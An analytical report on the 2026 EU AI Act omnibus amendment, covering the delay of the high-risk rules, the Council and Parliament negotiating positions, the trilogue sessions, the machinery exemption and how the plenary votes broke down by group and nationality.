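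She is right about the hiring tool, but "cosmetic" is too strong for some of the other changes. A machine builder no longer has to follow the Act's core requirements directly, and a mid-cap's maximum fine for most breaches can fall by three-quarters.

EDRi considers the same law a dangerous rollback. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Raposo compares the law with the much lighter one she wanted, while EDRi compares it with the 2024 Act. Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, takes a middle position in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. He thinks the omnibus gave the business lobby much of what it wanted and shows a shift in the EU's priorities, but also closes some urgent gaps in protection.

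### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts, and better data would narrow them.

| Question | What people claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What does compliance cost a small provider? | At most €10,000, or €319,000 plus €150,000 a year | Accounts from companies that have completed a conformity assessment |
| Why were the standards late? | Industry held them up, or the job was large and the law unfinished | Attendance, drafts and votes in the standards committees |
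| Will companies rush systems to market? | Yes, to escape the rules, or too few to matter | Launch dates before and after December 2027 |
| How much harm does the delay cause? | Serious harm, or little while enforcement is missing | Independent audits of systems launched during the delay |
| Does the delay make Europe more competitive? | Yes, through lower costs, or no | Investment and use of AI, compared with similar firms outside the Act's scope |

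The two cost figures differ by a factor of more than thirty. According to the Parliamentary Research Service, the lower one comes from the Commission's original assessment of the AI Act. The Commission has since accepted that several costs could be higher. The business groups also attribute their figure to Commission analysis. The two figures probably count different things, since a company building a quality management system from nothing will pay far more than one adding a few documents to an existing system. The business groups also cite a third figure of €600,000 that includes certification, but most providers of Annex III systems will not need certification.

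The last two questions in the table will be the hardest to answer. Without a register of high-risk systems, researchers may struggle to find the ones they want to audit. AI is also changing so fast that it would be difficult to separate the delay's effect on investment from other influences.

Even perfect data would not settle every disagreement about the delay. The EU was late with its own preparations, so without a delay companies would have had to comply with vague requirements and risk fines for guessing wrongly. The delay leaves job applicants and benefit claimants without protections that the EU had promised them. Which is worse depends on how someone weighs a burden spread over many businesses against a serious wrong to a smaller number of people.

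The two sides also disagree about whether every protection can be weighed against economic benefits. Kokalari treats regulation as something to balance against competitiveness and investment. Isabelle Schömann of ETUC rejects that trade-off for workers' data and fundamental rights, saying that protecting them "is not a regulatory burden". If she is right, no estimate of the savings, however precise or large, would justify the delay.

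## From two negotiating positions to one law

Parliament and the Council both backed the delay before negotiating, but they needed three sessions to agree on the rest of the law.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March | Parliament, 26 March | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk start dates | Conditional, at latest 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same dates, fixed | Same dates, fixed | Same dates, fixed |
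| Nudifier ban | None | Yes, plus child abuse material | Yes | Yes, plus child abuse material |
| Marking deadline | 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Product laws moved to Section B | None | None | All twelve | Machinery only |
| AI literacy | Encouragement only | Encouragement only | Softer company duty | Softer company duty |
| Registration of exempt systems | Dropped | Shorter form | Shorter form | Shorter form |
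| AI Office | Own-model systems, large platforms | Wider, with exceptions | Wider, with exceptions and a national fallback | Wider, with exceptions |

### What the Council wanted

The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026. The Cypriot presidency said it had worked on the bill "with urgency", according to EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a New York business chamber's copy of the announcement. Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for Conventus Law (2026), describes the mandate as broadly in line with the Commission's bill. His description is fair for the marking deadline, where governments kept the full six-month extension, and for AI literacy, where they too preferred encouragement to a duty on companies. They also did not change the lists of product laws.

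The governments rejected the Commission's version on four other points. They set fixed start dates, restored the registration of exempt systems, added a nudifier ban, and restored the "strictly necessary" test for using sensitive data to look for bias. Parliament's committees did the same on all four, as Inside Privacy noted before the plenary vote, so there was little left to negotiate on them except the wording. The Commission does not vote on the result of a trilogue, so it had little prospect of restoring its own versions.

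Negotiators still had to settle the marking deadline, AI literacy, the limits of the AI Office's powers, the date for national sandboxes and, above all, AI in products.

### Two sessions without a deal

The negotiators planned to hold their first political meeting on the day of the March vote and finish by late April, according to MLex. Officials then worked through a table, roughly 170 pages long according to Belitz, that put the Commission's bill, the two positions and the draft compromise side by side. By 15 April they had settled some points, mainly technical ones, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*.

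The second session, on Tuesday 28 April, was supposed to be the last. It started at 1 p.m. Brussels time and ended twelve hours later without a deal. *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026) cites people with direct knowledge of the talks, who said that some countries and lawmakers had insisted on exempting industries that already had their own safety rules.

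Parliament planned to move all twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach. The Council would discuss only technical adjustments, according to Conventus Law. Casovan writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the Commission did not support the plan either.

Neither side was united. The governments of Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary opposed the move, Agence Europe reported, but Germany's wanted at least part of it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had told German chief executives in April that he would try to free industrial AI from what he called a regulatory "straightjacket", according to Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

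McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, accepted the case for reducing overlap but warned that handing AI over to product laws could turn out "deregulatory rather than simplifying". His public doubts about the demand that was holding up the deal probably made Kokalari's job harder.

Casovan reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN-CENELEC, was also worried. He hoped legislators would leave the structure of the high-risk rules alone, because changing it would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work. The EU was postponing the rules largely because the standards were late, so a change that delayed the standards further would have been counterproductive.

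Casovan also mentions speculation about an "alternative majority", which in Brussels usually means the EPP voting with the groups to its right instead of with the centre. Based on the European Parliament's June roll call, together they hold 377 of 718 filled seats, enough for a majority. But the obstacle was the Council, which no majority in Parliament could have outvoted.

After the session, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while careful European companies faced "regulatory chaos". Her claim about Big Tech is harder to follow than the one about European companies, because the collapse made it more likely that the high-risk rules would start on time, which is not what the big technology companies had been lobbying for.

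### What would have happened on 2 August

Both institutions wanted the later dates and could in principle have passed them on their own. But in trilogues, nothing is normally agreed until everything is agreed, so the dates had to wait for a deal on lifts and toys.

If the omnibus had not become law in time, the AI Act would have applied as written in 2024:

- Anyone launching a new hiring tool after 2 August would have needed a conformity assessment first, with almost none of the standards available.
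- Tools already on the market would mostly have been exempt until their design changed significantly.
- Every generative system would have had to mark its output immediately.
- There would have been no nudifier ban.

Even without a delay, the high-risk rules would not have applied to insulin pumps and other Annex I products for another year, until August 2027. Much of the coverage wrongly implied that all the high-risk rules were about to start.

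In countries without a market surveillance authority, nobody could have enforced the new duties at first. The EU could still have postponed the rules in the autumn, but until then companies would have had obligations that most legislators thought they could not reasonably meet.

Belitz told companies to treat 2 August 2026 as the real deadline and any relief as a bonus. Those that had paused their compliance work in late 2025 had to restart at once, he wrote, and starting from zero was "no longer realistic before August". The advice was legally sound but rather expensive to follow. A provider that hired consultants on 29 April would have learned eight days later that it probably had until December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* still advised companies after the deal not to plan solely on the later dates, since these would apply only if the law was adopted before 2 August.

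The deadline probably weakened Parliament's bargaining position on products. If the talks failed, the original Act would apply, with all twelve laws still in Section A. Spain's minister Óscar López said his country did "not want to go back on the AI Act", so that outcome was tolerable to Spain in at least one respect. It was the worst available outcome for Kokalari, who would have lost both the carve-out and the delay.

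The end of Cyprus's presidency on 30 June also put some pressure on the talks, because Ireland, which held the next presidency, might have taken them in another direction.

### The nine-hour session

Two days after the collapse, ministers met informally in Cyprus. Markus Richter, a German state secretary, proposed moving industrial products out of the Act's direct scope and leaving the rest in Section A. Officials had meanwhile been discussing the softer options that ended up in the law, such as limits on duplicated duties and a narrower class of products whose AI counted as high-risk.

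The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that the institutions called the third session at short notice, for Wednesday 6 May, with 13 May as a fallback. Virkkunen said the day before that she was "very confident" of a deal. The negotiators spent much of the night on industrial AI and emerged at 4:39 on Thursday morning, according to Table.Briefings.

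Parliament gave up most on products. It had asked for twelve laws and the Council accepted one. Kokalari called this "a major battle" and complained that the Council was less ambitious about cutting bureaucracy, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. She denied that the machinery exemption was a favour to Germany, saying that companies in many countries had complained about the rules. A news report included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* partly supports her. It names the Dutch company ASML alongside Germany's Siemens among the companies that had asked for the exemption. But the outcome is very close to what Richter had proposed a week earlier, and the German government pushed hardest.

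Elsewhere Parliament did better:

- **Marking:** the final date came one month after Parliament's and two months before the Council's.
- **AI literacy:** the Council dropped its encouragement-only version and accepted a duty on companies.
- **Nudifiers:** both sides already wanted a ban. The Council got its separate ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, and the negotiators rewrote the test for providers.
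- **AI Office:** Parliament lost its fallback for national authorities.

None of these differences seems to have come close to preventing the deal. A European source told Agence Europe on the eve of the session that the positions on the AI Office, the sandboxes and the new bans were "not that far apart".

Some official summaries are unreliable on how the Commission can limit duplicated duties. In the Council's account of the final law, reproduced in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission does this through implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto. The published regulation requires delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block. The difference is quite important for anyone worried that the Commission could quietly weaken the AI Act.

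Industry groups were lukewarm about the deal. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery exemption but called the deal a "missed opportunity" for medical devices, a sector where it says 95% of companies are small or medium-sized. CCIA Europe called the postponement the "bare minimum". Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, told Bracy that the changes were positive but "minor steps".

Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP worried that legislators had rushed the original Act in 2024 and were now rushing its repair. She wondered what the Act would have looked like if they had taken more time. The muddled exception for police systems in Article 75 suggests that the omnibus could have used more time too.

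### From the deal to the Official Journal

After the deal, the text needed only formal approval, but this took several steps. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The European Parliament's June resolution records that the Council sent a letter the same day promising to accept Parliament's position. The promise covered only the agreed text, so a successful amendment in plenary could have reopened the negotiations with weeks to go.

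Parliament's two committees backed the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light from European Parliament's* (2026) reports.

In plenary, two groups on the right opposed the agreement or sought to change it. The Patriots tabled a motion to reject it, and the ECR tabled amendments, which Pisonero Hernàndez describes in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. One amendment would have specified that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, although the Act already exempts most of that. Another would have tied high-risk status to a genuine safety function.

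On 16 June Parliament rejected the Patriots' motion by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. It then adopted the agreed text by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and so never voted on the ECR's amendments.

The Council approved the law on 29 June. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from the week before, had recommended treating it as an "A" item, which ministers normally approve without debate. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, after Ireland had taken over the Council presidency from Cyprus. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

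### Where 146 votes went

Support in plenary fell from 569 votes in March to 423 in June, even though 17 more members voted in June.

| Group | For in March | For in June | Abstained in June | Against in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 167 | 1 | 0 |
| S&D | 101 | 114 | 11 | 4 |
| Patriots for Europe | 83 | 20 | 51 | 6 |
| ECR | 74 | 13 | 62 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 57 | 11 | 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 38 | 35 | 9 | 2 |
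| The Left | 9 | 8 | 2 | 31 |
| ESN | 25 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Members outside any group | 15 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| **Total** | **569** | **423** | **174** | **57** |

The Patriots, the ECR and ESN together cast 149 fewer votes in favour than in March, slightly more than Parliament's overall net loss. They also accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. The S&D cast more votes in favour mostly because more of its members took part, since the share of its voting members in favour fell from 95% to 88%.

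The ECR, the Patriots and ESN all gave much the same reason, which was that the law did not go far enough. Piotr Müller said in the debate on 15 June that the ECR would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The three groups on the right had already found the March text too timid, though, and most of their members had still voted for it. The obvious change by June was the loss of eleven of the twelve product laws, which had been the most deregulatory part of Parliament's position. These groups were also endorsing a final result in June, whereas in March they were only sending negotiators to ask for something. They could abstain to show their disappointment and still get the delay, because the EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens had 373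 votes in favour between them, more than half of those cast. Only six members of the three groups voted against.

Nationality mattered as well. Only seven of the 73 French members who voted were in favour, and 57 abstained, almost a third of all abstentions. Italian and Polish members cast another 51. The French Patriots withheld their support, as did most of the French liberals and Socialists, according to Szczepanski. French liberals had also cast nearly all of Renew's abstentions in March.

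The groups' statements in the debate did not reliably predict how their members voted. Renew agreed with the right that the simplification was too modest, but 57 of its 68 voting members supported the law. The Greens and The Left objected that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, though both welcomed the nudifier ban. Most of The Left voted against the law, while 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported it. By June, rejecting the deal would have meant going without the ban and risking the chaos that van Sparrentak had complained about in April.

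The rapporteurs made it easy for members with different aims to support the same text. According to the European Parliament, Kokalari told the plenary that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara spoke of extending some deadlines and "preserving the AI Act's architecture". McNamara's description is more accurate, since most of the Act was already in force or about to start.
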